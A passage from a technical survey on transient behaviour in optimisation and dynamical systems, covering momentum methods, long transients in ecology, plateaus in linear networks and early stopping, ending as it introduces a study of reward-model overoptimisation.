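$$x_t=t\rho^{t-1}x_1-(t-1)\rho^{t}x_0.$$

Mohammadi and colleagues take the largest value of $|x_t|$ over all pairs of starting errors $(x_0,x_1)$ of total length 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its square is the sum of the squares of the two coefficients:

$$J^2(t)=(t-1)^2\rho^{2t}+t^2\rho^{2t-2}.$$

They prove that no other axis does worse, so this is the exact worst case for the whole problem. The same result holds for Nesterov's method with its own best rate, $\rho=1-2/\sqrt{3\kappa+1}$.

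The peak comes at about $t=-1/\ln\rho$. For heavy ball, this is close to $\sqrt\kappa/2$, and the peak's height is close to $\sqrt\kappa/(\sqrt2\,e)$, or $0.26\sqrt\kappa$. Both grow with the square root of the condition number $\kappa$, so when $\kappa$ is 100 times larger, the peak is about ten times higher and comes about ten times later.

For $\kappa=1000$, the heavy-ball method has rate $\rho=0.939$. The table compares its worst case with that of gradient descent, run at the step size that gives gradient descent its best asymptotic rate.

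| Step | Heavy ball | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8.25 | 0.97 |
| 50 | 3.06 | 0.90 |
| 74 | 0.995 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.82 |
| 200 | 0.0009 | 0.67 |

The heavy-ball error can reach 8.25 times its initial size at step 16, and it is guaranteed to stay below its initial size only from step 74 onward. Gradient descent's error never rises, and its worst-case error is lower than heavy ball's until about step 77. By step 200, heavy ball's worst-case error is about 700 times smaller than gradient descent's. On the same problem, the error of Nesterov's method can peak at 14.0 times its initial size, at step 27.

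The two starting points that give the worst case at step 16 lie on opposite sides of the minimum along the flattest axis. The method uses the gap between them as an initial velocity and keeps 88 per cent of the velocity at each step. Because the gradient along this axis is weak, the iterates travel far past the minimum before they turn back.

The heavy ball method's error can grow before it converges, even from the usual start, in which the two starting points coincide. Danilova, Kulakova and Polyak (2018), in *Non-monotone Behavior of the Heavy Ball Method*, proved that the error can reach at least $\sqrt\kappa/(2e)$ when each starting point is at distance 1 from the minimum. The error grows this much from the usual start if it lies along the steepest axis. When $\kappa=1000$, the best step size is 3.76 divided by the curvature along that axis, nearly twice the largest value at which gradient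 descent converges. The first step therefore takes the error from 1 to −2.76, and the oscillation widens until it reaches 11.6 at step 16. Because the objective depends on the square of the error, its excess over the minimum rises to about 136 times the initial value.

The lower bound for this problem is 5.8, about half the true peak of 11.6. That peak is larger than Mohammadi and colleagues' maximum of 8.25 because they divide the error by the length of the pair of starting errors, which is $\sqrt2$ here. On their scale, the peak from the ordinary start is 8.23.

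### Coupled methods with identical eigenvalues

Some methods update two sets of variables together, a leader that follows its own rule and a follower that keeps adjusting to it. In bilevel optimisation, for example, an outer method tunes a setting while an inner method fits a model under the current setting. Ariq and Wiest (2026), in *Transient Amplification in Cascaded Gradient Methods*, analyse the case where the leader does not respond to the follower. The simplest example, with one variable each, has the matrix

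$$\begin{pmatrix}\gamma&0\\c&\gamma\end{pmatrix},$$

where $\gamma$ is now the factor by which each error shrinks by itself and $c$ is the strength of the coupling. The leader's error passes to the follower at every step, and the follower accumulates it, which gives a term $ct\gamma^{t-1}$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $c=1$, the error grows 37-fold. With $c=0$ it never grows, and yet the eigenvalues are the same. Any prediction based only on eigenvalues must therefore be wrong, for at least one of these two systems, by an amount of order $c/(1-\gamma)$.

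Ariq and Wiest prove that this pair is the worst case in any number of dimensions, as long as the leader's and follower's own matrices both shrink errors at least as fast as $\gamma$ and the coupling is no stronger than $c$. This gives an exact value for this class of methods, replacing the Kreiss bound and its factor of $n$. The worst case occurs only when the coupling links the slowest directions of the leader and the follower. With $\gamma=0.995$, rotating a coupling of fixed strength from a slow direction to a fast one reduced the peak from 73.8 to 1. For couplings with random directions in 200 dimensions, the median peak was 1.04.

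Without noise, even a high peak delays convergence relatively little in a long run. With $\gamma=0.99$, the uncoupled error falls to a millionth of its initial size after 1,375 steps. The coupled error, with its 37-fold peak, takes about 2,140. In general the delay is of order $\log(1+c/(1-\gamma))/(1-\gamma)$, so a peak ten times higher adds only a fixed number of steps.

Persistent noise makes the peak far more expensive. If random shocks of variance $\sigma^2$ hit the leader at every step, the variance of the follower settles at

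$$\frac{\sigma^2c^2(1+\gamma^2)}{(1-\gamma^2)^3}.$$

Every shock starts its own transient. The squared height of each transient is of order $c^2/(1-\gamma)^2$, and about $1/(1-\gamma)$ of them overlap at any time, so the follower's variance grows as $1/(1-\gamma)^3$. For $\gamma=0.99$ and $c=1$, the follower's variance is about 250,000 times $\sigma^2$, and the leader's is about 50 times $\sigma^2$. Halving $1-\gamma$ multiplies the follower's variance by about eight.

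The cubic law assumes that $c$ stays fixed as $\gamma$ approaches 1, but Ariq and Wiest point out that it shrinks when the follower runs gradient descent on a quadratic. A smaller step size slows the follower and weakens the coupling in proportion, so $c=(1-\gamma)s$, where the sensitivity $s$ measures how far the follower's best answer moves when the leader moves by one unit. The variance then grows only like $s^2/(1-\gamma)$, so the follower's fluctuations are the leader's, scaled by $s$. In the noiseless case, if the leader shrinks at the same rate in every direction and the follower does not overshoot, the amplification is at most $1+s$ however slow the two are, so a large peak requires a sensitive follower.

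A follower that jumps straight to its best answer for the leader's latest position accumulates no error from earlier steps. One exact Newton step, which uses the curvature as well as the gradient, can do this. However, the follower still has to move $s$ units for each unit the leader moves, and each exact step can take a lot of computation on a large problem.

### Ways to avoid or reduce the growth

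Nesterov's method has an easy remedy on quadratics. If the two starting points are equal, Mohammadi and colleagues prove that the distance from the minimum never exceeds its initial value. On the flattest axis, setting $x_0=x_1=1$ in the formula for a double eigenvalue gives

$$x_t=\rho^{t-1}\big(\rho+t(1-\rho)\big).$$

The growing term is now multiplied by $1-\rho$, and the decay always outweighs it. Equal starting points are the usual choice, so the peak of 14.0 will not occur in an ordinary run on a fixed quadratic. It could still matter if the objective changes partway through, because the method then starts on the new problem with its existing velocity. The remedy fails for heavy ball because the eigenvalue on the steepest axis is $-\rho$, so the two terms that nearly cancel for Nesterov's method add instead.

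A remedy for both methods is to restart, which means discarding the accumulated velocity and continuing from the current point. Mohammadi and colleagues describe adaptive restarts as an effective heuristic for reducing oscillation, and Danilova and colleagues note that choosing when to restart requires knowing how large a deviation to expect. The formula for $J(t)$ helps with this on a quadratic whose condition number is known.

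Another approach is to report the average of the iterates. Danilova and Malinovsky (2021), in *Averaged Heavy-Ball Method*, prove that this can reduce the peak considerably when one axis is much flatter than the others. In their example, $\kappa=10^8$ and the second-flattest axis has at least 40,000 times the curvature of the flattest. With a smaller step size and $\beta\approx0.96$, the largest deviation is at most about 7 per cent of its value at the best heavy-ball settings.

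Averaging contributes little to that figure, since the same bound applies to the ordinary iterates at the milder settings. Those settings are also very slow in the long run, because on the flattest axis each step removes only about 0.000025 per cent of the error. The best settings remove 0.02 per cent, so the milder ones need about 800 times as many steps for the same reduction. Users already seem to accept some loss of speed. According to Danilova and Malinovsky, people rarely use the theoretically best settings in practice and therefore see less growth in the error.

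### Beyond quadratics

The exact formulas require every step to multiply by the same matrix. When the curvature varies from place to place, the matrix does too, and the known results are weaker.

Near a minimum, a smooth function is almost quadratic, and a local theory of Polyak's heavy ball method builds on this. *Polyak's Heavy Ball Method Achieves Accelerated Local Rate of Convergence* (2024) includes a bound in which the error shrinks at almost the rate given by the spectral radius. The bound contains an unspecified constant, which can be large enough to allow a large early peak in the error. It also applies only while the iterates stay close to the minimum, and transient growth could carry them out of that region.

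Mohammadi and colleagues study Nesterov's method on all functions whose curvature stays between two positive numbers with ratio $\kappa$, using the standard settings for such functions. The largest possible peak still grows like $\sqrt\kappa$, and for $\kappa=1000$ it lies between 15.4 and 54.8. The lower figure comes from a quadratic, so it is unclear whether other functions are any worse. Equal starting points are also a less certain remedy here, because the bound that Mohammadi and colleagues cite for that case, $\sqrt{\kappa+1}$, does not rule out growth.

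Danilova and colleagues take a different route for heavy ball and look for a quantity that never rises. If the curvature is at most $L$, $\eta<1/L$ and $\beta\le\sqrt{1-\eta L}$, they show that this holds for

$$f(x_t)-f^*+\frac{1-\eta L}{2\eta}\,\|x_t-x_{t-1}\|^2,$$

where $f^*$ is a lower bound on $f$. The expression resembles the total energy of a rolling ball, with the height first and the energy of motion second. With equal starting points there is no motion at first, so the objective can never exceed its initial value, even if it is not convex. But the condition $\eta<1/L$ excludes the best settings for an ill-conditioned quadratic, where $\eta$ is close to $4/L$. Under an additional assumption they also prove convergence, at a guaranteed rate of $1-\eta\mu$ per step, where $\mu$ is the smallest curvature in the strongly convex case. This is no better than the guarantee for gradient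 descent.

It is harder to say how much of this applies to neural networks. *Non-normal spectral signatures of instability in neural network training dynamics* (2026) argues that momentum makes training non-normal, and gives the example of a single parameter on a quadratic of curvature 5, with $\eta=0.18$ and $\beta=0.9$. Both eigenvalues of the update matrix are inside the unit circle, but its norm is 5.1 and the norms of its powers stay above 1 for about 30 steps, whereas there is no growth without momentum.

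That norm combines the parameter with the stored momentum, and nearly all of the 5.1 comes from the gradient added to the momentum. If the parameter starts at distance 1 from the minimum with no momentum, its distance becomes 0.1, then 0.8, then 0.89, and never exceeds 1 afterwards. The example shows that the matrix is non-normal, but the parameter itself has no transient growth in that run.

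## Dynamical systems that stay away from their limit for a long time

Transient growth carries iterates away from the solution, but a method can also stay far from its limit because it has almost stopped moving. The iterates hardly change for thousands of steps, then move quickly elsewhere. Mathematicians study this behaviour in *dynamical systems*, which are rules for how a state changes over time. Gradient descent is a dynamical system, and with a small step size $\eta$ it closely follows the differential equation $x'=-\nabla f(x)$, where $x'$ is the rate of change of $x$ and one unit of time corresponds to $1/\eta$ steps.

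An *attractor* is a state or a pattern of motion that nearby states approach and then stay near, such as a stable fixed point or a repeating cycle. In *Transient phenomena in ecology*, Hastings, Abbott and colleagues (2018) call a regime a *long transient* if it looks like an attractor for a long time and then gives way to another regime over a much shorter time. Several mechanisms produce long transients, and the duration depends on different factors in each.

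### Ghosts of vanished fixed points

The equation $x'=r+x^2$ has two fixed points when $r$ is negative, a stable one at $-\sqrt{-r}$ and an unstable one at $\sqrt{-r}$. As $r$ rises to zero they merge, and for positive $r$ there are none. This merger is a *saddle-node bifurcation*. If $r$ is positive but tiny, $x$ still moves very slowly near zero, where its speed is only $r$. The time it takes to pass is

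$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\frac{dx}{r+x^2}=\frac{\pi}{\sqrt r},$$

which is 314 time units for $r=10^{-4}$ and 3,142 for $r=10^{-6}$. Half of that time goes on crossing the interval from $-\sqrt r$ to $\sqrt r$, which is only 0.02 wide in the first case. The slow region is called a *ghost* of the lost fixed point. In optimisation it corresponds to a nearly level shelf on a slope. With a step size of 0.1 and $r=10^{-6}$, gradient descent needs about 31,000 steps to cross the shelf, although there is no minimum on it.

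Morozov, Abbott and colleagues (2020), in *Long transients in ecology*, describe a ghost in a model of oxygen and phytoplankton, the microscopic algae that produce much of the sea's oxygen. With $c$ for the oxygen concentration and $u$ for the density of phytoplankton, both in dimensionless units, the model is

$$c'=\frac{Au}{c+1}-\frac{uc}{c+c_2}-c,\qquad u'=\Big(\frac{Bc}{c+c_1}-u\Big)u-mu.$$

The terms in the first equation represent the oxygen that the phytoplankton produce, the oxygen they consume and the oxygen lost in other ways. In the second equation, phytoplankton grow faster when there is more oxygen, compete with each other and die at rate $m$. The parameters are $B=1.8$, $c_1=0.7$, $c_2=1$ and $m=0.2$.

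At a production rate of $A=1.9$ there is a stable state with oxygen at about 0.51 and an unstable one at about 0.13. Lowering $A$ brings them together until they merge at $A\approx1.3838$, with oxygen at about 0.227. When $A$ is below 1.3838, every population eventually dies out. Morozov and colleagues ran the model at $A=1.38$, starting from $c=0.8$ and $u=0.24$. Oxygen fell quickly, stayed within 10 per cent of its ghost value from about time 30 to about time 300, and then collapsed.

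The simple formula accounts for this delay well. Near the point of merger, the two equations reduce approximately to $s'=-(0.000111+0.521s^2)$, where $s$ is the distance of $c$ from 0.227. By this equation, $c$ spends about 263 time units within 10 per cent of the ghost value, compared with about 270 in the simulation. If $A$ were a hundred times closer to the critical value, the whole passage would take ten times as long.

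*Nullclines, Subnullclines and the Asymptotic and Transient Attractors in Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics* (2026) reports numerical support for an inverse power law of this kind in a model of evolving populations. *Instant cost and delayed reward* (2026) adds a delay for offspring to mature to a related model. The delay easily destabilises ordinary fixed points, but it makes the ghosts last longer. *Generalized saddle-node ghosts and their composite structures in dynamical systems* (Koch, 2026) provides algorithms for finding ghosts, including chains and loops of ghosts that a system passes through in turn.

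### Passing a saddle

A *saddle* is a fixed point that attracts along some directions and repels along others. Suppose that the repelling direction has growth rate $\lambda$ and that the state arrives at distance $\delta$ from the saddle along it. The distance grows as $\delta e^{\lambda t}$ and reaches 1 after

$$t=\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda}.$$

With $\delta=10^{-6}$ and $\lambda=0.1$, the delay is about 138 time units. Arriving a million times closer only doubles the delay, and halving $\lambda$ also doubles it. By contrast, the delay at a ghost is nearly the same for every run that crosses the whole slow region.

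Gradient descent with step size 1 on $\tfrac12(x^2-0.1y^2)$ produces a training curve with a long plateau followed by a rapid drop. The first step sets $x$ to 0, and every step multiplies $y$ by 1.1, so $y$ takes 145 steps to grow from $10^{-6}$ to 1. After the first step, the next hundred or so lower the function by a total of about 0.00001, and the last 45 lower it by 0.05.

Some systems return to their saddles repeatedly. In a standard predator–prey model, the populations can follow a cycle that passes close to two saddles, one with no animals and one with prey but no predators, and they linger near each on every round. Morozov and colleagues also discuss three species that compete like rock, paper and scissors. Each round brings that system closer to its saddles, so each stay is longer than the last by a constant factor and the system never settles.

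The logarithm also appears in systems that are far from a fixed point. Pasion and Magpantay (2026), in *Nonequilibrium Transient Centers in Continuous-Time Systems*, follow a single observed quantity, such as the number of people infected in an epidemic. This number can stay near zero for a long time while the rest of the population changes in ways that lead to an outbreak, so a flat curve for one quantity does not imply that the whole system has stopped changing. If the observed quantity's rate of change starts at $G$ and keeps growing by a factor of at least $e^m$ per unit of time, the rate reaches a threshold $S$ within $\tfrac1m\ln(S/|G|)$.

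### Transient chaos

A system is *chaotic* if tiny differences between states grow exponentially while the motion stays within bounds. The map $x\to4x(1-x)$ is a simple example, and its orbits wander irregularly between 0 and 1 for ever. If the factor is $4+\epsilon$ instead of 4, a gap about $\sqrt\epsilon/2$ wide opens around $x=\tfrac12$. An orbit that lands in the gap jumps above 1 and then runs off to minus infinity. A wandering orbit hits the gap with a probability of about $\sqrt\epsilon/\pi$ per step, so the fraction still wandering after $t$ steps is about

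$$e^{-t/\tau},\qquad \tau=\frac{\pi}{\sqrt\epsilon}.$$

For $\epsilon=10^{-4}$ the mean lifetime $\tau$ is 314 steps, the same number as for the ghost with $r=10^{-4}$. But here about a tenth of the orbits escape within 33 steps, and one in twenty lasts more than 940. An orbit that has already wandered for 1,000 steps will still last another 314 on average.

In some systems the lifetime rises much faster than $\pi/\sqrt\epsilon$ as the parameter $p$ approaches its critical value $p_c$. Morozov and colleagues give the law $\tau\propto\exp[k(p-p_c)^{-\gamma}]$ for the lifetime $\tau$ of *supertransients*. With $k=1$ and $\gamma=\tfrac12$, reducing $p-p_c$ from 0.01 to 0.0025 raises the exponential from 22,000 to 485 million. The same reduction in $\epsilon$ would only double $\pi/\sqrt\epsilon$.

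Lifetimes do not always follow a single exponential. Chai and Kantz (2024), in *A conceptual predator-prey model with super-long transients*, let the growth factor in such a map vary with the food supply:

$$x_{n+1}=(3+y_n)x_n(1-x_n),\qquad y_{n+1}=y_{n-1}-a(x_n-x_{n-1}).$$

Here $x$ stands for cattle, $y$ for grass and $a$ for the strength of the link between them. Every orbit eventually escapes, which represents extinction in the model. Some escape early, with exponentially distributed lifetimes. In a middle group, the probability of lasting beyond $T$ steps falls like $T^{-1/2}$, so about 71 per cent of the orbits that reach any given age also reach twice that age. The longest-lived orbits keep returning to a regular three-step cycle between bursts of chaos. When $a$ is below about 0.005, their mean lifetime scales as $e^{-7073a}$, so lowering $a$ by 0.001 multiplies it by about 1,200.

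### Fast and slow variables

A long transient needs neither a lost fixed point nor a saddle if some variables are simply much slower than others:

$$u'=f(u,v),\qquad v'=\epsilon\,g(u,v).$$

When $\epsilon$ is small, $u$ quickly settles to its equilibrium for the current value of $v$, then follows that equilibrium as $v$ changes over a time of order $1/\epsilon$. Gradient descent on a quadratic with one steep and one flat axis is a linear example, with $\epsilon = 1/\kappa$.

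With nonlinear equations, the slow phase can end abruptly. Spruce budworms, whose caterpillars eat fir needles, breed much faster than the trees grow. The insects can stay rare for many generations while the foliage slowly recovers, and then multiply suddenly. Morozov and colleagues also give an example with two competing species in which the eventual survivor seems to be dying out for the first twenty time units.

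### Populations that have not settled

Ecologists have traditionally analysed population models by finding their attractors. Alan Hastings argued in 2004 that transients may matter more on the timescales ecologists care about, and he and colleagues developed the argument in 2018. A population that has spent many generations in a long transient may change suddenly even though its surroundings have not changed. The usual explanation for such a shift is that slowly changing conditions have just pushed the system past a tipping point. A ghost also involves a tipping point, but the system may have passed it many generations earlier.

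Their review lists field and laboratory cases, among them these four:

| Population | Change | Duration before or during the change |
|---|---|---|
| Flour beetles in a laboratory | Nearly constant numbers, then large oscillations | 15 generations (70 weeks) |
| Voles in Europe | Switches between cyclic and non-cyclic numbers | 60 generations (about 30 years) |
| Fish off eastern Canada | From small forage fish to large bottom-dwelling fish | 5–8 generations (20 years) |
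| Water plants in Dutch lakes | From clear water with plants to turbid water | 1–5 generations (1–5 years) |

The beetles are probably the best evidence that passing close to a saddle can cause the delay. A model that describes their numbers quite accurately has a saddle, and the quiet period occurred in only some of the experiments that started with similar numbers, as one would expect if the delay depends on how close a population comes to the saddle.

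The Dutch case is a weaker example of a long transient. Researchers followed about 70 shallow lakes after a period of low water had let plants spread. When the water rose, some lakes became turbid at once and others stayed clear for more than four years. A ghost could explain the delay, but Morozov and colleagues require a long transient in ecology to last "much longer" than one generation, and the delay lasted only a few. For several of the other cases, the 2018 review says only that a similar mechanism may be involved. The models show that a shift can happen without an immediate external cause, but the field data rarely rule out other causes.

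### Telling a long transient from a limit

Suppose two systems follow $x'=r+x^2$ from $x=-1$, one with $r=10^{-6}$ and the other with $r=-10^{-6}$. After 1,000 time units, the first is at −0.0006 and the second at −0.0013, so measuring $x$ to the nearest hundredth would show no difference between them. But the second has almost reached its limit, while the first will reach infinity at around time 3,140.

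Pasion and Magpantay (2025), in *Long-Lasting and Slowly Varying Transient Dynamics in Discrete-Time Systems*, define a *transient centre* as a point near which some runs stay arbitrarily slow for arbitrarily long but eventually speed up. They prove that a stable fixed point cannot be a transient centre. Someone who has the equations can therefore rule out a transient centre by showing that the point is stable, but a finite record of a slow run does not show whether the nearby point is stable.

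Ecologists sometimes try to reconstruct the equations from observed data. Hastings and colleagues consider some of these techniques promising, but warn that existing methods can miss an approaching shift or give costly false alarms. Users of an optimisation method don't need to reconstruct the update rule because they already know it. They can test for a saddle, where the gradient is zero and the curvature is negative along some direction. Near a ghost, the gradient is small but never zero, and it is harder to tell how far the nearly flat region extends.

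Noise can shorten or lengthen a transient, which complicates all the formulas for duration. With $\lambda=0.1$, random kicks of about 0.001 near the saddle would cut the delay from 138 time units to roughly 69, because the state would no longer start within a millionth of the saddle. *Effects of stochasticity on the length and behaviour of ecological transients* (Hastings, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of each effect. If nearly all the salmon in a population breed at age two, large and small year classes alternate for a long time, and random variation in the breeding age ends the alternation sooner. In a predator–prey system whose oscillations would otherwise slowly die out, random disturbances can keep them going indefinitely.

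Noise can create a long transient in a system that would otherwise have none. A population with two stable states may stay near one for a long time until a run of disturbances pushes it to the other. *Ghost channels and ghost cycles guiding long transients in dynamical systems* (2023) compares how long noisy systems stay near saddles and near ghosts, and argues that ghosts describe real long transients better.

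The length of a transient depends on how it is defined. Gorban (2020), in *Singularities of transient processes in dynamics and beyond*, distinguishes the time at which a system first comes within a chosen distance of its limit, the total time it spends outside that distance, and the time after which it stays within that distance. Take the error $0.95^t\cos(0.3t)$ and a distance of 0.1. The error's magnitude first falls below 0.1 at step 5, exceeds 0.1 at 33 steps in total, and stays below 0.1 from step 44 on. The traditional definition for linear systems, the time in which the error's envelope shrinks by a factor of $e$, gives 19.5 steps. A user who stopped at the first small error, at step 5, would not see its magnitude grow back to 0.59 by step 10.

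Gorban adds that a slow approach in a real system may have an external cause, such as drifting conditions, or may only seem slow because the model has the wrong limit. He advises looking for causes within the dynamics first. Chemists who saw slow changes in catalytic reactions had immediately attributed them to external drift, although the reactions themselves could have produced them.

### Plateaus in deep linear networks

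Saddles occur even in *deep linear networks*, the simplest neural networks with more than one layer. These networks multiply their input by several weight matrices in turn. A single matrix could compute the same function, but training several makes the learning dynamics nonlinear. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) showed that such networks can go through long plateaus followed by rapid drops in the loss.

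The smallest case has two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, whose product should equal a target $s$. The loss is $\tfrac12(s-w_1w_2)^2$, and it has a saddle at $w_1=w_2=0$. If the weights start equal, they stay equal, and their product $u$ satisfies

$$u'=2u(s-u).$$

When $u$ is small, it grows at a rate proportional to itself, so training has to amplify a tiny starting value before the loss changes noticeably. The time to reach half the target is $\frac{1}{2s}\ln\frac{s-u_0}{u_0}$, where $u_0$ is the starting product. This is the saddle formula with a small correction.

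Now suppose the network has to learn two independent features of the data, with targets 1 and 0.1, and all weights start at 0.001. With a step size of 0.01, the first feature is half learned after about 690 steps and the second after about 5,760. The loss starts at 0.505 and drops to 0.005 when the network learns the first feature. Between steps 1,500 and 3,000 it falls by less than 1 per cent. The network has still learned almost nothing of the second feature by then, and the loss will eventually approach zero, but someone looking only at the loss over these steps could easily conclude that training had finished.

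Starting with larger weights shortens a two-layer plateau only a little, because the duration depends on the logarithm of the starting size. The effect is much greater with three layers. For three equal weights $w$ and a target of 1, $w'=w^2(1-w^3)$, so a small starting weight $w_0$ takes about $1/w_0$ time units to grow. A starting weight of 0.001 therefore takes about 1,000 time units, or 100,000 steps at the same step size. The logarithmic formula does not apply to three layers because the curvature at the origin is zero in every direction.

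These calculations require linear networks, uncorrelated inputs, and starting weights that keep the features separate. Networks used in practice are not linear, and their plateaus may have another cause. Delayed generalisation, in which the test loss improves long after the training loss has become small, may also have another cause.

### Large learning rates and transient chaos on MNIST

Gradient descent can be chaotic even with a single parameter. The function $\tfrac14w^4-\tfrac12w^2$ has minima at −1 and 1, both with curvature 2. Once the step size exceeds 1, the iterates no longer converge to either minimum, and at some larger step sizes they are chaotic.

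Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (*Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, 2025) looked for chaos in a network with one hidden layer of 64 units and about 50,000 parameters. They trained it to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training images, using all the images at every step to eliminate sampling noise. At a learning rate of 0.01, the loss fell smoothly. At 7.5 it fell irregularly but still converged, and at 20 the network learned nothing useful.

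To test for chaos, they trained copies of a network whose starting parameters differed by at most $10^{-8}$. At a learning rate of 10, the distance between copies grew exponentially for about 30 steps and then levelled off. The growth rate averaged 0.68 per step across 50 starting points, so the distance nearly doubled with each step. This sensitivity appeared at learning rates between about 1 and 10. Training reached 90 per cent accuracy on the test images in the fewest steps at a learning rate of about 7.5, which was also where almost every starting point began to show exponential divergence.

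They conclude that chaos helps because it makes the network explore more widely early in training. The experiments show that fast training and chaos occur at the same learning rates, but there is a simpler explanation. Longer steps make more progress, so training should speed up as the learning rate rises, until instability makes the steps less effective. Training should then be fastest near the onset of instability even if chaos contributes nothing. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to vary the chaos while keeping the step size fixed.

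The pattern does not seem to be limited to one network. Jiménez-González and colleagues found qualitatively similar results with deeper and convolutional networks and on CIFAR-10. In a follow-up, *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026), they reduced each training run to a single number per step and found the same exponential divergence. But 90 per cent accuracy is a low target for MNIST, where good classifiers exceed 99 per cent, so the learning rate that reaches it soonest may not be the best for a longer run. Jiménez-González and colleagues also leave open what happens with the small random batches that people usually use to train neural networks.

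## Problems where the limit is a worse answer than an earlier step

Running an optimiser to convergence does harm when the minimum of the loss is not the solution the user wants. The iterates may then pass close to a good solution on their way to a worse one. This can happen even in least squares, where the loss is quadratic.

### Noise in the weak directions

Suppose a measurement $y$ depends on an unknown quantity $x^*$ as $y=sx^*+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Every linear least-squares problem splits into separate problems of this kind, one for each *singular value* $s$ of the matrix that relates the unknowns to the measurements. If $s$ is small, the unknown barely affects the measurement, so the data determine it poorly.

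Gradient descent on $\tfrac12(y-sx)^2$ converges to $y/s$, which equals $x^*+\varepsilon/s$. The limit therefore has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2/s^2$, which can be very large in a weak direction. The curvature is $s^2$, so each step multiplies the distance from the limit by $1-\eta s^2$. Starting from zero, the iterate after $t$ steps is

$$x_t=\varphi_t\,\frac{y}{s},\qquad \varphi_t=1-(1-\eta s^2)^t.$$

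The *filter factor* $\varphi_t$ rises from 0 to 1, quickly in strong directions and slowly in weak ones. The expected squared error is

$$(1-\varphi_t)^2\,(x^*)^2+\varphi_t^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{s^2}.$$

The first term comes from the part of the true value that is still missing from the estimate, and it shrinks as the run goes on. The second comes from the noise, and it grows.

When $\eta=1$ and $\sigma^2=0.04$, a direction with $s=1$ reaches its limit in one step, and its expected error there is only 0.04. The table shows a weak direction with $s=0.1$ and a true value of 1, for which $\eta s^2=0.01$ and $\sigma^2/s^2=4$. The last two columns give the expected squared mismatch with the measurement used for fitting and with a fresh measurement of the same quantity.

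| Step | Filter factor | Squared error | Mismatch, fitted data | Mismatch, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 22 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.032 | 0.048 |
| 51 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.018 | 0.050 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 1.74 | 0.007 | 0.057 |
| Limit | 1 | 4.00 | 0 | 0.080 |

The error is smallest at about step 22. From step 51 onward, the iterate is worse on average than the initial guess of zero, although the fit to the training data improves at every step.

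This behaviour is called *semi-convergence* in the study of inverse problems, which involve reconstructing a cause from indirect measurements, such as an image from X-ray projections. *A multi-level preconditioned Krylov method* (2013) gives an example from tomography, with 1 per cent noise added to simulated scans of a 160-by-160-pixel image. Each solver's error reached a minimum, but a user could not know in advance how many iterations this would take, or detect the minimum from the mismatch with the data.

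The difference in error between the best step and the limit depends on the noise. If the noise variance in the example were 0.0004, the error would be lowest at step 324, at 0.0385, and only slightly higher in the limit, at 0.0400.

### Choosing the step at which to stop

Gradient descent on least squares is called *Landweber iteration* in this field. *Uncertainty Quantification for Landweber Iteration with Randomized Normal-Operator Approximation* (2026) notes that it needs a suitable stopping rule when the data are noisy. *Bandlimited signal reconstruction from orthogonally-projected data* (2025) describes the aim as stopping when the two parts of the error are similar in size. In the example, the two parts are equal at about step 40, where the error is 0.89, but a user cannot compute either part without knowing the true value.

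The discrepancy principle needs only the noise variance. It stops the run when the mismatch with the data has fallen to the noise level, since a closer fit would mostly reproduce noise. In a problem with many directions like the one in the table, the mean squared mismatch falls to 0.04 at about step 11. The expected error there is 0.84, close to the best possible 0.80.

When the noise level is unknown, as it usually is in machine learning, the user can set aside some data as a *validation set*, measure the loss on it during the run, and keep the iterate with the lowest loss. The last column of the table has its minimum at the same step as the true error, but the minimum is shallow, so a small validation set can easily lead the user to choose the wrong step. *A Statistical view of Iterative Methods for Linear Inverse Problems* shows that a data-driven choice can work well in theory, because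 the mean squared error of the chosen iterate is essentially at most that of the best iterate plus a term of order $1/n$.

A validation set can identify the best step only for the quantity measured on it. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), language models fine-tuned on a narrow task reached their lowest validation loss after about two epochs, but their scores on the task held steady as the loss rose. Their ability to follow general instructions often declined. When an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on one task, its accuracy on a test of this ability fell from 0.78 to 0.73 after two epochs and to 0.34 after eight.

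### Early stopping as a penalty

*Ridge regression* adds a penalty $\tfrac12\lambda x^2$ to the loss, which discourages large values of $x$. The minimum of the new loss is

$$x=\frac{s^2}{s^2+\lambda}\cdot\frac{y}{s}.$$

The ridge regression solution has the same formula as the early-stopping solution, but with a different filter factor. Both factors are close to 1 in directions with large singular values and small in directions with small ones, and they are roughly equal if $\lambda=1/(\eta t)$. For a singular value of $s=0.1$, with $\eta=1$ and $t=22$, the factor is 0.20 for early stopping and 0.18 for ridge regression.

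The relation is closer than this resemblance suggests. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, prove that each iterate of gradient descent from zero, with a small enough step size, is the exact minimum of a penalised least-squares problem. The weight of the penalty varies with the direction:

$$\lambda_t(s)=\frac{s^2}{(1-\eta s^2)^{-t}-1}.$$

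In the example, stopping at step 22 gives the same answer as converging fully with a penalty weight of 0.040.

Early stopping can also be compared with ordinary ridge regression, which has the same weight in every direction. For very small step sizes, the expected squared error of early stopping is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression with the matching $\lambda$. If the true values are equally large on average in all directions and the user tunes both methods perfectly, the error of early stopping is between 1 and 1.22 times that of ridge regression.

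The small advantage arises because the same $\lambda$ is then best in every direction, while any single stopping step is a compromise. With $\sigma^2=0.04$ and true values of 1, the best $\lambda$ is always 0.04, but the best step is 24 for $s=0.05$, 22 for $s=0.1$ and 12 or 13 for $s=0.3$.

### Optimising a learned reward

Developers of language models often train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The reward model is only a proxy for what people want. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when the language model optimises such a proxy too far. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained proxies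 with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on pairs of answers ranked by the gold model's scores.

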